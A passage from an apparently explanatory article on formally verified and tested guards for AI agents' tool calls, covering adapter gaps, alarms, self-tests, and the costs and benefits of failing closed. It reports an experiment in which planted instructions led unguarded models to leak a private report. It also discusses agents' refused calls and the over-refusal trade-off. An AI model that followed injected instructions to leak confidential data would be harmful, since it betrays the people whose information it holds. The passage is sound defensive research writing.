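Cedar's production engine is written in Rust, and Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for proving Rust programs correct were not yet good enough. So they prove properties of a shorter version written in Lean, and run millions of random inputs a day to test whether the two versions agree. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more.

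LEANGUARD and Agenra also depend on every relevant call going through the guard, and an application that uses Cedar has to request a decision each time and enforce it. This is the same problem as finding every route to `check`. Adapters bring back the other half of the 100-path problem. If an adapter reads only the first 100 paths in a call, a forbidden path at position 101 gets through, even though the guard correctly applies its rules to the first 100 and the theorem remains true.

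A wrong tool description has the same result. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

A missing rule can be as bad as a wrong description. Shivakumar and colleagues had two models handle a private report, of which agents were allowed to send only a public summary. Planted instructions led one unguarded model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and the other in one of 20. Agenra and a simple handwritten guard both stopped all of these. But when the researchers later replayed the agents' calls, Agenra's guard, although proved, let through five that the unproved handwritten guard refused, because Agenra's original policy didn't say which tool had to produce the text. The researchers have since added that rule.

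### Alarms and self-tests

If a team believes that a branch can't run, an alarm in it costs almost nothing. As long as the belief is correct, the alarm never sounds, so it can't wear anyone out with false warnings. If it sounds once, the team has a witness, provided the alarm records enough to reproduce the case:

```
if length(paths) > 100:
    send_alert("path list over the cap", length(paths), unattended, version)
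    return "deny"
```

Refusing the call matters as much as sending the alert, because a forbidden call can do its damage before anyone reads a message. Someone also has to receive the alert, which is where Knight Capital's 97 e-mails failed. The record should contain only what it needs, since a path list or an error message may reveal private information.

A self-test tries the guard before the scaffold accepts any work. The scaffold adds an invented path to the real deny list, then passes a few sample calls to `decide` without running any tool:

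| Sample call | Required result | Original function, attended | Original function, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 paths, the last one the invented path | "deny" | "ask" | "allow" |
| One permitted path | "allow" | "allow" | "allow" |

The original function fails the first test in both modes, so a scaffold with this self-test would not start. All three rewrites pass. The second test is needed because a guard that refuses everything would pass the first. Agenra's workflow analysis has a similar safeguard. If it finds neither a forbidden sequence of calls nor a useful one, it labels the policy "vacuous" instead of safe.

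Self-tests are better at catching configuration problems than unknown bugs. They can reveal that a settings file didn't load or that the sandbox never started, but someone would write a self-test for long lists only if they already suspected that long lists were a problem. A scaffold that runs for days should also repeat its self-tests, especially after its settings change.

### The case against failing closed

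Standard security advice favors failing closed. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a widely used list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. In 2025 it added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" as the tenth category, which covers 24 of the weakness classes in MITRE's catalogue, according to CPO Magazine. *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), by the security training company Secure Code Warrior, says a program can go wrong by failing to prevent an unusual situation, failing to detect it, or responding badly. The 100-path function detects the long list but responds badly. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a summary of the list, advises programmers to check inputs early, catch errors and "fail closed, not open".

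MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* is too broad to diagnose a particular fault, and MITRE prohibits using it to label real vulnerabilities. The advice also omits the downsides of refusing.

One such drawback is lost service, as when an oversized file stopped Cloudflare's software and took many websites offline. But a program can refuse an action without crashing. The rewritten `check` rejects a single tool call, and the agent can continue its other work.

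A more serious objection is that people switch off a check that refuses too much, and then have no protection. They have an incentive to do so, since the agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests completed more work with automatic approval on, even though far more attacks succeeded. But these experiments don't measure how often real users switch checks off. Sankar and colleagues used simulated customers, and Shivakumar and colleagues have not studied how easily developers can write Agenra's policies.

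Explaining refusals seems to help. When LEANGUARD's message said only that a call had not run, agents solved 68.9% of the customer-service tasks, down from 72.7%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. When the message also included the rule and a hint, they solved 70.9%. Refused calls fell from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated themselves less. After a refusal, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. That share is still small, but many of the refused actions should never have gone ahead.

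LEANGUARD can also search for a permitted version of a refused call, such as a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, it found a provably acceptable change for 88, typically in two milliseconds. The researchers ran this search only after the experiments, so they don't know how much it would have helped the agents.

Users also need a way to let one action through without turning the guard off for everything else. Agenra lets a reviewer approve one exact call, and the approval expires once the agent uses it. If the agent edits the message after the approval, it has to ask again. The approval doesn't override the other rules, so it can't release a confidential report.

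Whether to fail open or closed also depends on what is at stake. Let q be the share of unchecked calls that are harmful, H the harm one of them does, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate call. Failing closed is better on average when:

> q × H > (1 − q) × C, which means q > C / (C + H)

If a harmful call does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, failing closed is better once about one unchecked call in 1,000 is harmful. Past logs are a poor guide to that rate because they contain few attacks. For a spelling or formatting check, a bad call may do so little damage that failing open makes sense. For a deny list, a harmful call usually does a lot of damage, while a needless refusal often does little because the agent can split the list and try again.
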